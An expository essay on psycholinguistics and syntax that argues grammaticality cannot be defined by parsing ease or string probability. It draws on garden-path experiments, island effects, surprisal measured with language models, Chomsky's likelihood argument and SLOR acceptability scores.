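*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) measured parsing difficulty in 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word. One item was "The little girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm despite having asked for beef", in which somebody feeds lamb to the girl. On questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", people answered 44% correctly, compared with 91% on questions about ordinary sentences. Many readers therefore finished the sentence without finding the only structure that the grammar allows.

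### Ungrammatical strings that pass

Readers can also miss grammatical errors. In 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas asked people to rate strings like "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated", which has three subjects but only two verbs, because the maid's verb is missing. People rated such strings about as highly as the complete versions, in which the maid "was cleaning every week". Gibson and Thomas suggested that readers under a heavy memory load forget that they were expecting the middle verb. The effect varies between languages. Shravan Vasishth and colleagues reported in 2010 that German readers, who are used to verbs at the ends of clauses, did slow down when one was missing. Ease of reading therefore differs between the two languages even though both require a verb for each of these subjects.

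"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but it is hard to say what it means. "More people" requires a comparison between two numbers of people, and "I have" doesn't supply the second. Alexis Wellwood and colleagues found in 2018 that people accept such strings more readily when the event described can be repeated, which suggests that people who accept the Russia example are comparing numbers of trips.

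"The key to the cabinets are on the table" differs from both, because people make this error as well as overlook it. Adger points to experiments by Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller in which speakers made the verb agree with a nearby noun that was not the head of the subject. He also cites Matthew Wagers and colleagues, who found in 2009 that a nearby plural affects readers when the verb is wrong but not when it is right. If the rule allowed agreement with the nearest noun, readers should have some trouble with "The key to the cabinets is on the table", but they don't. Adger takes the asymmetry as evidence that the error arises during processing.

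Adger also argues from history. Agreement endings are fragile over time, and children hear errors of this kind. If ease alone governed agreement, some languages should have developed verbs that agree with whatever noun phrase comes just before them. He knows of none, though in some languages a verb can agree with the nearer of two nouns joined by "and". The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a functionalist could reply that such agreement would no longer help listeners find the subject.

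Huang and colleagues included agreement errors in the same experiment as the garden paths, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows how much longer readers spent on the word after the critical one, compared with a matched sentence without the problem.

| Example | Grammatical? | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb **remained** calm | Yes | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb **remained** calm | Yes | 150 ms |
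| The girl found the lamb **remained** calm | Yes | 64 ms |
| If the supervisor changes, the schedules **deserves** further inspection | No | 57 ms |

The two hardest garden-path sentences slowed readers well over twice as much as the agreement error did, and the statistical intervals are far apart. No threshold of difficulty can therefore classify these sentences as grammatical and the error as ungrammatical. Reading time on one word captures only part of the difficulty, but the low accuracy on the comprehension questions also suggests that the garden-path sentences were harder to parse. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may have attributed the agreement errors to a misprint or to their own faulty memory. If so, readers recovered the intended structure easily and still recognised that something was wrong, which the proposal rules out.

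### A parser with unlimited memory

An obvious way to repair the definition is to ask what people could parse if they never ran short of memory, time or attention. Such an ideal reader would match the rat, the cat and the dog with their verbs, consider every structure for "The horse raced past the barn fell", and notice that the maid has no verb. The repaired definition therefore classifies many of the hard cases correctly.

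Defining grammaticality as ease of parsing for an ideal reader fails to account for agreement errors. The structure and meaning of "The key to the cabinets are on the table" are already clear to an ordinary reader, and extra memory would only make them clearer. The ideal reader will reject the string only if it has the English agreement rule, which forbids a plural verb with a singular subject. "The child seems sleeping" poses the same problem. To specify what the ideal reader accepts, one has to list the structures it may build, which means writing a grammar.

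Miller and Chomsky arrived at the idealisation from the opposite direction. They argued that any device with limited memory, including a human being, will leave out some grammatical sentences or let in some ungrammatical ones. The argument assumes that the grammar sets no limit on how deeply clauses can nest, which Christiansen and Chater dispute. Miller and Chomsky still thought memory limits mattered, and proposed judging any model of speakers by whether its failures resemble human ones. A theory of parsing difficulty can pass that test without specifying which strings are grammatical.

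Colin Phillips has defended the view that grammar and parser are one system. On this view, people build grammatical structures word by word as they listen, and what linguists call a grammar describes the same system while ignoring its limits. This would mean one fewer mental component, but defining grammaticality would still require syntax, because the single system would have to distinguish permissible structures from impermissible ones.

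### The dispute over islands

Islands are the hardest case, because linguists disagree about whether they are ungrammatical at all. An island is a structure out of which a question word cannot normally move. Sprouse (2007), in *Continuous Acceptability, Categorical Grammaticality, and Experimental Syntax*, gives examples with four kinds of island:

- "Who do you wonder whether Susan met?"
- "Who did you hear the rumor that David likes?"
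- "Who do you think the email from is on the computer?"
- "Who did you leave the party because Mary kissed?"

Most generative linguists have attributed islands to constraints in the grammar since John Ross described islands in 1967. In 1993, Robert Kluender and Marta Kutas proposed that they result from limits on memory instead. A reader who meets "who" at the start of a question has to remember it until its place in the sentence becomes clear. Starting a complex clause also takes effort. Kluender and Kutas argued that a reader can manage either task alone, but runs out of capacity in an island because both have to be done at once.

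In 2010, Philip Hofmeister and Ivan Sag found that people rate some island violations higher, and read them faster, when the question begins with a fuller phrase such as "which employee" instead of "who". A fuller phrase should be easier to retrieve from memory, whereas a constraint on moving question words should apply equally to both. The finding shows that processing affects how acceptable people find these violations, but not whether it explains the whole effect, since an ungrammatical string can also be easier or harder to read.

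Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips (2012), in *A test of the relation between working memory capacity and syntactic island effects*, tried to separate the two explanations with a factorial design, which crosses the length of the movement with the type of clause:

| | Short movement | Long movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clause | Who thinks that John bought a car? | What do you think that John bought? |
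| Island clause | Who wonders whether John bought a car? | What do you wonder whether John bought? |

If *r* is the average rating, the island effect is the drop in acceptability that remains after allowing for the separate costs of long movement and of the island clause:

$$(r_{\text{ordinary, long}} - r_{\text{island, long}}) - (r_{\text{ordinary, short}} - r_{\text{island, short}})$$

Suppose people rate the sentences on a seven-point scale. With short movement, the ordinary clause scores 6 and the island clause 5.5. With long movement, the ordinary clause scores 5. Long movement therefore lowers the rating by 1 point, and the island clause lowers it by half a point. If these were the only two reductions, the sentence with both would score 4.5. If it scores 3, the island effect is the 1.5-point difference.

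Either a grammatical constraint or an overloaded memory would explain the missing 1.5 points. If overload is the cause, people with better memories should show a smaller effect. The researchers tested over 300 native speakers of English on four kinds of island, using two rating methods. They measured memory by serial recall, in which people repeat a list in order, and by the n-back task, in which people say whether an item matches the one a set number of places earlier. They found no evidence that either measure was related to the size of the island effect.

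Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2012), in *How do individual cognitive differences relate to acceptability judgments?*, replied that the tasks may measure the wrong thing, because Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips had not shown that the scores predict ratings of sentences that are hard to process but clearly grammatical. If serial recall predicted how people rate double centre-embedding but not islands, the missing correlation would count heavily against the memory account. The objection is serious because, without that comparison, the missing correlation may only show that recalling word lists has little to do with understanding sentences. The island effect also combines four ratings, each with its own error, so any true correlation is harder to detect. And if islands exceed everybody's capacity, differences between people need not affect their ratings, but this last defence gives up the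 prediction that made the memory account testable.

In a handout on islands, Dan Michel contrasts accounts based on a fixed capacity with the newer view that reading difficulty comes from retrieving the right item among similar ones, and proposes testing individual differences in retrieval as a better measure. The retrieval view fits Hofmeister and Sag's results with "which employee" better than a simple limit on storage does.

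People tend to rate a grammatical structure higher after meeting it several times, and Sprouse reasoned that this can happen only if they can build the structure. In four experiments with 17 to 24 students each, he presented island violations 10 or 14 times and found no significant rise in ratings. William Snyder had found a rise for two kinds of island in 2000, but Sprouse thinks Snyder's participants were trying to give equal numbers of yes and no answers. Sprouse's samples were small, and Rui Chaves and Jeruen Dery later found that ratings of some subject-island violations rise with exposure. They concluded that such sentences sound bad partly because speakers rarely meet them.

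Other researchers have explained islands by frequency or discourse. "What did Mary whisper that Bill bought?" sounds worse than the same question with "say". Yingtong Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is largely because "whisper" rarely takes a clause with "that". Adele Goldberg argues that speakers cannot question part of what they are presenting as background. Her account explains why "Who did you hear the rumor that David likes?" is odd, since the rumour's content is not the main point of the sentence.

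In 2020, Anne Abeillé and colleagues tested the related idea that a question focuses its question word, which should clash with a backgrounded subject, while a relative clause usually focuses nothing. They found that English and French speakers accept moving a phrase out of a subject in relative clauses like "a car of which the colour delighted the buyer", but not in the corresponding questions. A constraint that mentions only subjects and movement cannot explain this difference. A generative linguist could write separate constraints for questions and relative clauses, but would need an independent reason for the distinction.

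Syntactic constraints may therefore explain little or nothing about some islands. If so, fewer facts would need a syntactic explanation, which would weaken the claim of explanatory independence. Grammaticality still wouldn't reduce to processing, because "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical even though it is easy to parse.

### Grammars as frozen preferences

Processing may once have determined the rules of grammar, even if it does not now. John Hawkins holds that the preferences of speakers and listeners become fixed conventions of grammar. His evidence comes partly from cases where speakers can still choose the word order. English speakers often move a long object to the end, as in "She gave to her brother the book that he had wanted for years". Japanese puts verbs last, and its speakers tend to put long phrases first. Both habits speed up parsing in the same way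 as the position of English prepositions does. Hawkins argues that where a grammar fixes the order, it is mostly the one that speakers would prefer for this reason. On this view, the positions of English prepositions and Japanese postpositions both began as preferences and later became rules.

Newmeyer, who accepts much of Hawkins's evidence, replied to the wider usage-based movement in *Grammar Is Grammar and Usage Is Usage* (2003). He argued that rules can originate in use without a speaker's present grammar being a record of use. For instance, people often talk in fragments, but they understand those fragments by using their knowledge of complete sentences.

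Frozen rules support his view. "She put the book it on" is ungrammatical, although it delays the preposition by only one short word, which can hardly trouble a listener. "She put the book that her brother had brought back from Lisbon on the table" is grammatical, although the listener waits much longer for "on". If the effort of parsing each sentence decided whether it was grammatical, English speakers would accept the first and reject the second. Hawkins can accept this, since a preference that has become a convention no longer depends on the effort in each case.

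Islands could have the same history. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg suggested in the 1980s that some constraints on movement exist because they help the parser, although they are now part of the grammar. We would expect the memory results of Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips on this view, because even a speaker with an excellent memory learns these constraints.

### Whether difficulty is only surprise

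If people find a word difficult only because they did not expect it, then defining grammaticality by ease of parsing would amount to defining it by probability. John Hale and Roger Levy developed this account of difficulty as surprisal theory, which holds that the time a word takes to process increases linearly with its surprisal. On this theory, readers stumble on "fell" after "The horse raced past the barn" because "fell" is very improbable there. Researchers can measure how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences, and the theory predicts the same figure for garden-path sentences like this one.

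van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, tested this with two neural language models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on soap-opera dialogue. Each bit added about 2 milliseconds. Readers slowed down by 15, 28 and 22 milliseconds per word in three kinds of garden path, and the models predicted much less. They also predicted more difficulty for the 15-millisecond kind than for the 28-millisecond one. To show how much the theory demands, van Schijndel and Linzen took an effect of 70 milliseconds from an earlier study and a generous rate of 4 milliseconds per bit. The critical word would then have to be about 185,000 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in its control.

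The larger experiment by Huang and colleagues found a wider gap between predicted and observed slowdowns. Readers took 202 milliseconds longer on "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", but the language model GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of only 7 milliseconds. It also predicted similar difficulty for all three garden paths in the table above. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) had given more weight to syntactic predictions, which brought the estimates closer to the human figures but still left them far too small.

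Surprisal underpredicts the difficulty of garden-path sentences mainly when readers go back to reread. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 readers and compared their reading times with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers moved straight on from the critical word of a garden path, they spent 17 milliseconds longer on it than in the control sentence, and GPT-2 predicted 12. When they went back to reread, they spent an extra 313 milliseconds before moving past the word, and the best prediction was 29. Changing the shape of the relation between surprisal and reading time wouldn't help, because words with similar surprisal took much longer to read in garden paths. Where a word had a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, reading that included going back took 802 milliseconds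 in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden paths. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted even smaller effects.

The natural interpretation is that readers who go back are repairing a structure that has failed. But language models may also consider more possible structures at once than people can. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with models that build explicit syntactic structures, allowing them to keep between 1 and 1,000 at a time. Keeping only a few increased the predicted difficulty, but it remained far too small, even when the researchers removed every structure compatible with the correct reading. *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026) favours a different way of keeping a limited set of structures. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen doubt that the choice of method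 matters, because their models already gave the critical word too high a probability under the wrong structure.

Nobody yet has a good general measure of repair. In *Surprisal Outperforms Other Automatically Computable Predictive Metrics*, Vrazitulis, McCurdy and Vasishth applied five alternatives to surprisal, most of them based on memory, to Huang and colleagues' data. They also combined three of the five with a count of how much the sentence's structure changes at the critical word. None did systematically better than surprisal.

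Surprisal theory also gained recent support from *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-2 was trained further on human reading times for garden-path sentences. The adjusted models predicted the slowdown on sentences they had not seen, including other kinds of garden path, and their predictions for ordinary texts improved too. They did not predict difficulties that probably come from memory. So a language model's surprisal can match garden-path difficulty, although training on text alone has not produced a model that does this.

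Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that some such model must always exist. Let *d* be the difficulty of a word *w* in context *c*, and define a model *q* by

$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(w \mid c)}}{Z(c)}$$

where *Z(c)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of each word then equals its difficulty plus a constant for that context, whatever the pattern of difficulty was. The theory becomes testable only with independent grounds for choosing the model, such as known limits of human memory. Yoshida and colleagues' results go beyond this construction, since their models generalised to new sentences, but they still used reading times to find the probabilities that were supposed to explain reading times.

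Grammaticality could not be defined as ease of parsing even if a language model's surprisal tracked human difficulty exactly. Such a model would have to assign higher surprisal to "remained" in the grammatical sentence "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" than to "deserves" in the ungrammatical "the schedules deserves further inspection". A model that better predicted what readers find hard would more often rank a grammatical sentence below an ungrammatical one.

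## Grammaticality and the probability of a sentence

The most direct way to replace grammaticality with probability is to call a string grammatical if people are likely enough to say it. In 1955 the linguist Charles Hockett described the work of grammarians in roughly these terms, as simplifying usage by counting very improbable strings as impossible and all others as possible. Chomsky's argument from likelihood was a reply to this idea and to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had shown in 1948 how to imitate English by choosing each symbol according to how often it follows the ones before it. Adger quotes a later sample in which every run of five words reflects real frequencies. It begins "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". Each short stretch sounds like English, but the whole is not a sentence.

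### Chomsky's argument from likelihood

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor its reversal, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English.
2. Any statistical model must therefore place the two strings equally far from English.
3. Speakers treat them differently, for example in intonation and recall.
4. So what speakers know about these strings is not how closely they approximate English statistically.

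Nobody disputes that speakers treat the strings differently. Chomsky's claim that no part of them had ever occurred was slightly wrong. In *The counterrevolutionary*, Kornai found "colorless green" in an 1887 mining journal, "ideas sleep" in an 1868 book and "sleep furiously" in a 1932 book. The error hardly matters, since Chomsky could have picked stranger words.

The argument fails at the step from "never occurred" to "equally far from English". Suppose that "green" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of texts and "ideas" never follows it. If we estimate probabilities by relative frequency, "ideas" has probability 0/1,000 after "green". One zero makes the product of a string's word probabilities zero, so both of Chomsky's strings get zero. But relative frequency is a poor way to estimate probabilities. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, compares using it to drawing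 a curve through every point in a set of measurements, which fits them perfectly but predicts the next one badly. Statisticians instead reserve some probability for unseen events, which they call smoothing. I. J. Good had published one such method, due to Alan Turing and himself, in 1953. The crudest method adds one to every count. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "ideas" would then have probability 1/11,000 after "green".

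Smoothing alone does not answer all of Chomsky's argument. He also asked readers to complete "I saw a fragile" with "whale" or "of". If neither word has ever followed "fragile", adding one to every count gives both the same probability. Falling back on the frequency of single words is worse, because "of" is far more common than "whale". To get this example right, a model must use what it has learned about words that behave like "fragile".

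### Generalising over classes of words

Pereira's model does this with hidden classes. It predicts each word from the one before it, but the prediction passes through a class *c*:

$$p(\text{next word} \mid \text{word}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{next word} \mid c)\; p(c \mid \text{word})$$

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, with these probabilities:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that "green" belongs to the class | 0.9 | 0.1 |
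| Probability that "ideas" belongs to the class | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability that "ideas" comes next after the class | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Probability that "green" comes next after the class | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

The probability of "ideas" after "green" is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0091. The probability of "green" after "ideas" is 0.002 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00029. The model therefore favours "green ideas" over "ideas green" by a factor of about 31, even if neither pair was in its training text. It could have learned these numbers from phrases such as "green hills" and "old ideas", because "green" and "old" tend to come before the same kinds of word.

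The training procedure learns the classes from unlabeled text. It starts with guessed probabilities and repeatedly adjusts them to make the text more likely. Using classes also greatly reduces the number of probabilities to learn. For 10,000 words, a table of all word pairs has 100 million entries, while a model with 16 classes needs about 320,000. Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text and found that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order.

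Other models give very different ratios. The computer scientist Peter Norvig was concerned that Chomsky's famous sentence might itself have appeared in the newspapers, so in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* he repeated the test on books published between 1800 and 1954, using a cruder model without classes. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure for trigrams (sequences of three words).

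| | Treatment of unseen sequences | Sentence more probable than its reversal by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Generalises through 16 classes | about 200,000 |
| Norvig | Gives each a small probability | about 10,000 |
| Sprouse and colleagues | Falls back on word pairs, then on single words | about 38 |

The fallback probably explains why the trigram ratio is so small. Hardly any three-word sequence from either string occurs in ordinary text, so the model relies largely on the frequencies of single words, which are identical for the two strings. Pereira's model can still use the difference between "adjective then noun" and "noun then adjective", or something like it. The grammatical string's advantage multiplies across the four word pairs. Leaving aside the first words, an average factor of 21 per pair is enough to produce Pereira's ratio, whereas 2.5 per pair gives a ratio of 38.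 Norvig's model had no classes, but he reports that every word pair in the sentence had occurred before, which probably helped it.

Ranking the sentence above its reversal is also an easy test. Sprouse and colleagues asked people to compare all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words, two at a time. People preferred three of the orders to Chomsky's own, among them "Green colorless ideas sleep furiously". In comparisons between Chomsky's sentence and each of the other orders, the rankings from the researchers' trigram models differed from people's 35% of the time. The rankings from a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from word to word without a fixed limit, differed 12% of the time. The researchers corrected the scores for length and word frequency, but the correction could not affect these rankings because every order has the same five words.

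Pereira claimed only that a very simple model can meet "Chomsky's particular challenge". Adger accepts the calculation but replies that nobody, including Pereira, thinks such a model could define grammaticality. A model based only on neighbouring words gives a high probability to any string whose neighbouring words fit together, even if its distant parts don't. Chomsky made a separate argument about agreement between distant words.

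Chomsky had considered word classes in a footnote, where he declined to call a subtler link between statistics and syntax "unthinkable" but objected that people accept a longer run of adjectives before "house" than anyone has ever produced. This objection refutes a theory based on counts of whole sequences of classes, but not Pereira's model, in which one adjective can follow another any number of times.

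The classes in Pereira's model raise the question of whether it relies on syntax after all. Kornai points out that adjective-noun, noun-verb and verb-adverb pairs are common, which counts in the sentence's favour. If Pereira's classes resemble parts of speech, a defender of autonomy can say that the model succeeded by discovering some syntax. A defender of probability can reply that it did so from text alone. Both can be right, because a learner may find a category through statistics and still need it to state the rules.

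### Why no cutoff works

Chomsky made another claim that does not depend on unseen strings having zero probability. If we rank strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English, he wrote, we will find grammatical and ungrammatical ones "scattered throughout the list". If he was right, no cutoff ε can make this definition work:

$$\text{grammatical}(s) \iff P(s) \ge \varepsilon$$

In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) give a short proof that the definition fails. The probability of a sentence is the chance that a randomly selected sentence will be that one, so the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1. If *N* sentences each have a probability of at least the cutoff ε, their total is at least *N*ε, so *N* cannot be greater than 1/ε. With a cutoff of 0.01, English could have at most 100 grammatical sentences.

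A much lower cutoff would still exclude sentences for no grammatical reason, even though setting ε at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would leave room for 10¹⁰⁰ sentences, more than anyone will ever need. The probability of several sentences joined with "and" is very roughly the product of their individual probabilities. If each has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a string of four might pass and a string of six would fail, although "and" works the same way in both. Lau and colleagues, who oppose a purely categorical view of grammar, also reject the cutoff. They propose correcting probability for length and word frequency before using it to predict acceptability.

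In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) make a related point. If a language model gives any ungrammatical string a probability *q* above zero, at most 1/*q* strings can have a probability of *q* or more. Since there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, infinitely many of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. This is true however large the model is and however well it predicts text.

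The only way to avoid this problem is to give every ungrammatical string a probability of exactly zero. But people do say things like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a model that did this would underestimate the probability of such strings. It would also need a way to determine which strings are ungrammatical, which the definition was supposed to provide.

Both proofs rely on sentences having no maximum length, but Chomsky's claim was about strings of the same length, so the evidence on it has to come from examples and measurements. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, as Lau and colleagues note, but "yak" is a much rarer word. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People usually write about one moon, and in this case that outweighed the agreement error.

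Hu and colleagues also tested the claim on a large scale. They pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English collections and scored them with GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's Llama-3-70B (2024). They measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). No AUC exceeded 0.75, even when the researchers corrected for length. Newer models may do better, but a model that predicts text better also estimates more accurately how rarely people write about several moons.

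Chomsky was therefore right that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are scattered throughout a ranking by probability. But he went too far in adding that there seems to be "no particular relation" between the ranking and grammaticality, because the same two models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs.

### Probabilities over syntactic structures

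So far the probabilities have belonged to strings of words. They can also belong to the structures that a grammar builds, as Manning (2002), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, emphasises. In the simplest kind of probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability. Suppose that every sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, that a noun phrase is "dogs" with probability 0.2, that a verb phrase is a verb alone with probability 0.3, and that a verb is "bark" with probability 0.1. The structure of "dogs bark" then has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006. A string with several structures, such as "the shooting of the hunters", gets the sum of their probabilities:

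$$P(s) = \sum_{t \text{ with words } s}\;\; \prod_{r \text{ used in } t} p(r)$$

A probabilistic grammar gives the string "bark dogs" a probability of zero if no rule puts a verb phrase first. The rules determine which structures are possible, and the probabilities indicate how often people use them.

Whether a theory of grammar is probabilistic is therefore a separate question from whether it denies the autonomy of syntax. The rules in this example mention only noun phrases, verb phrases and verbs, so a definition of grammaticality based on them is still syntactic after probabilities are added. Conversely, someone who calls a string grammatical if and only if its meaning is coherent denies autonomy without using probabilities. Norvig observes that a categorical grammar is a probabilistic one that allows only the values 0 and 1. If so, using probabilities cannot in itself make a theory of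 grammar wrong. Nor can it in itself make the theory explain grammaticality, since the explanation may come entirely from the rules.

Manning wants to do more than add probabilities to an existing grammar. He argues that linguists draw sharp distinctions that are absent from usage. For example, Carl Pollard and Ivan Sag accepted "We regard Kim as an acceptable candidate" and rejected "We regard Kim to be an acceptable candidate", but Manning found that the *New York Times* had printed "neither physicians nor patients regard expense to be a consideration". In 300 uses of "regard" from the newspaper, each pattern that Pollard and Sag accepted made up at least about 1% of the total, and the ones they rejected were rarer. With a cutoff of one in ten, only two patterns would have counted as grammatical, and with a cutoff of one in a thousand, all of them would have.

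This is good evidence that Pollard and Sag were wrong about "regard", though 300 examples are few for estimating rare patterns. It is weaker evidence that grammaticality is frequency, because Manning counted how often a verb occurs with a noun phrase and an infinitive, and that is already a syntactic description. He also concedes that frequency alone gives the wrong answer about which phrases a verb selects. With "retire", phrases like "in December" are about seven times as common as destinations like "to Wyoming", yet linguists have reasons to tie the destination more closely to the verb. For example, "He plans to retire to Wyoming in December" sounds more natural than "He plans to retire in December to Wyoming".

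Manning also suggests how one might derive grammaticality from probability. A sentence can be improbable because few people want to say what it means. To remove this effect, he would calculate how probable each form would be if all meanings and contexts were equally likely, so that people went on holiday to North Dakota as often as to Paris. The more probable a form was under these conditions, the more grammatical it would be. This would solve the problem of the moons example, but the proposal has two problems of its own. No probability distribution can make infinitely many meanings equally likely, so someone would have to restrict the list of meanings. Speakers also often prefer one grammatical way of expressing a meaning to another. For example, they rarely choose "That they will win is unlikely" over "It is unlikely that they will win". An agreement error that people make often could therefore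 come out as more grammatical than a correct sentence that they usually avoid.

Manning's view does conflict with self-containedness, because he counts speakers' preferences among forms as part of grammar and accepts that these preferences often depend on the discourse. A generative linguist can instead assign the same preferences to performance and leave the rules unchanged. The two sides disagree about what belongs in a grammar, but both can accept that grammaticality is irreducible.

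### Differences of degree and of kind

Adger replies to Pereira that a statistical model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical strings only by likelihood, while people treat them as different kinds of thing. He argues that capturing this behavior would require mapping the model onto something "which, in the end, amounts to grammaticality".

Adger is right that likelihood is the wrong scale for grammaticality. If ungrammaticality were just very low likelihood, making a sentence unlikely enough would make it sound like a mistake. "I saw a yak" is less likely than "I saw a cat", and "I saw a colorless yak" is less likely still, but neither sounds wrong in the way that "I saw a cats" does.

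Grammaticality may still have degrees. *Syntactic Structures* allowed for levels of grammaticality. A blog post, *degrees of grammaticality* (2015), argues that speakers are very consistent and categorical when they rank pairs such as Chomsky's, although the results are less clear with other tasks. But people would also agree about which of two men is taller, even though height is a matter of degree. Lau and colleagues similarly argue that clear cases look sharply different on any scale if they are far enough apart. Different behaviour, such as reading one string as a sentence and the other as a list, could also result from a graded quantity that passes some threshold, but that quantity could not be the probability of the string.

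Adger's stronger argument is that sequences of words are the wrong basis for a theory of grammar. In 2014 he and Jennifer Culbertson taught English speakers an artificial language that used English words but put modifiers after the noun. The participants learned phrases with one modifier, such as "boxes big" and "boxes three", and then had to produce phrases with two. If they had stored English word order as transitions between classes of words, they should have kept the numeral before the adjective and said "boxes three big". They overwhelmingly chose orders like "boxes big three" instead, as expected if they had stored which modifier belongs closest to the noun.

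This counts against any theory in which speakers' knowledge of word order consists of transitions like those in Pereira's model, but not against probabilistic grammars, because a grammar can group "big" with "boxes" before adding "three" with or without probabilities.

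## Predicting acceptability from corrected probability

Lau and colleagues tested how well a sentence's probability, corrected for length and word frequency, predicts speakers' ratings. They observe that acceptability comes in degrees, and that a language model with a suitable correction predicts those degrees fairly well. A categorical grammar, which only divides strings into grammatical and ungrammatical, cannot predict them without a theory of processing, and nobody has combined the two precisely enough. They tentatively conclude that the knowledge behind the judgments may itself be probabilistic. A speaker's grammar would then assign probabilities to both well-formed and ill-formed structures, instead of defining a set of well-formed ones.

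### How the correction works

Researchers call a formula that turns a model's probabilities into a prediction of acceptability a linking function. The best known is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced in 2012 for another task. For a sentence *s* of |*s*| words:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P_m(s) - \log P_u(s)}{|s|}$$

*P<sub>m</sub>(s)* is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence. *P<sub>u</sub>(s)* is its unigram probability, the product of its words' overall frequencies, which ignores context. Subtracting the second logarithm compensates for rare words, and dividing by the number of words compensates for length.

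The following numbers for "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are invented, and the logarithms are in base 10:

| | log *P<sub>m</sub>* | log *P<sub>u</sub>* | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −7 | −12 | 1.25 |
| I saw a yak | −11 | −16 | 1.25 |
| I saw a cats | −10 | −12 | 0.5 |

The model makes "I saw a cat" 10,000 times more probable than "I saw a yak". But "yak" is 10,000 times rarer than "cat", so the two sentences get the same SLOR. Raw probability would rank the ungrammatical "I saw a cats" above "I saw a yak", but SLOR ranks them correctly.

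Writing the model's probability as a product over words shows what SLOR measures:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i} \log \frac{P_m(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})}{P_u(w_i)}$$

Each term compares a word's probability in context with its overall frequency. Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information, so SLOR is the average association between each word and the words before it. In the example, "I saw a" makes "cat" and "yak" 100 times more likely than usual, and "cats" ten times less likely.

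A word can fit its context badly because of its meaning or its grammar. "I saw a fragile whale" should get a lower SLOR than "I saw a fragile vase", although both are grammatical. Lau and colleagues accept that their models mix syntax with meaning, but reply that people's judgments of acceptability do too. That is a good defence of SLOR as a predictor of acceptability, but a definition of grammaticality would have to separate syntax from meaning.

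Averaging also dilutes errors. The mistake in "I saw a cats" lowers the score by 0.75, but a mistake of the same size in a 40-word sentence would lower it by only 0.075. Clark, Giorgolo and Lappin (2013), in *Towards a Statistical Model of Grammaticality*, had therefore also tried scoring a sentence by its worst word, since one error is enough to make a sentence ungrammatical. They compared sentences from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English, with versions in which they had reversed the word order or swapped two words. The raw log probabilities of the three sets overlapped completely. With corrected scores, the best classifiers distinguished originals from reversals 98.9% of the time and from swapped versions 79.1% of the time. One swapped sentence, "It should be a match of a humdinger", got a very high score.

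### Testing the correction on human ratings

For the larger study, Lau and colleagues introduced errors by machine translation instead of swapping words, because they saw no unbiased way to choose which words to move. They took sentences of 8 to 25 words from the British National Corpus and used Google Translate to put them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. With the originals, this gave 2,500 test sentences. One original ended "their firepower was deadly". It came back from Spanish as "their firepower was mortal", from Norwegian as "their firepower fatal" and from Japanese as "firepower they were fatal". People rated the naturalness of each whole sentence on a four-point scale. The original averaged 3.69, the Spanish version 3.00, the Norwegian 2.40 and the Japanese 1.18.

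Raters recruited online chose between two options, chose among four or moved a slider. The average ratings from the three methods correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

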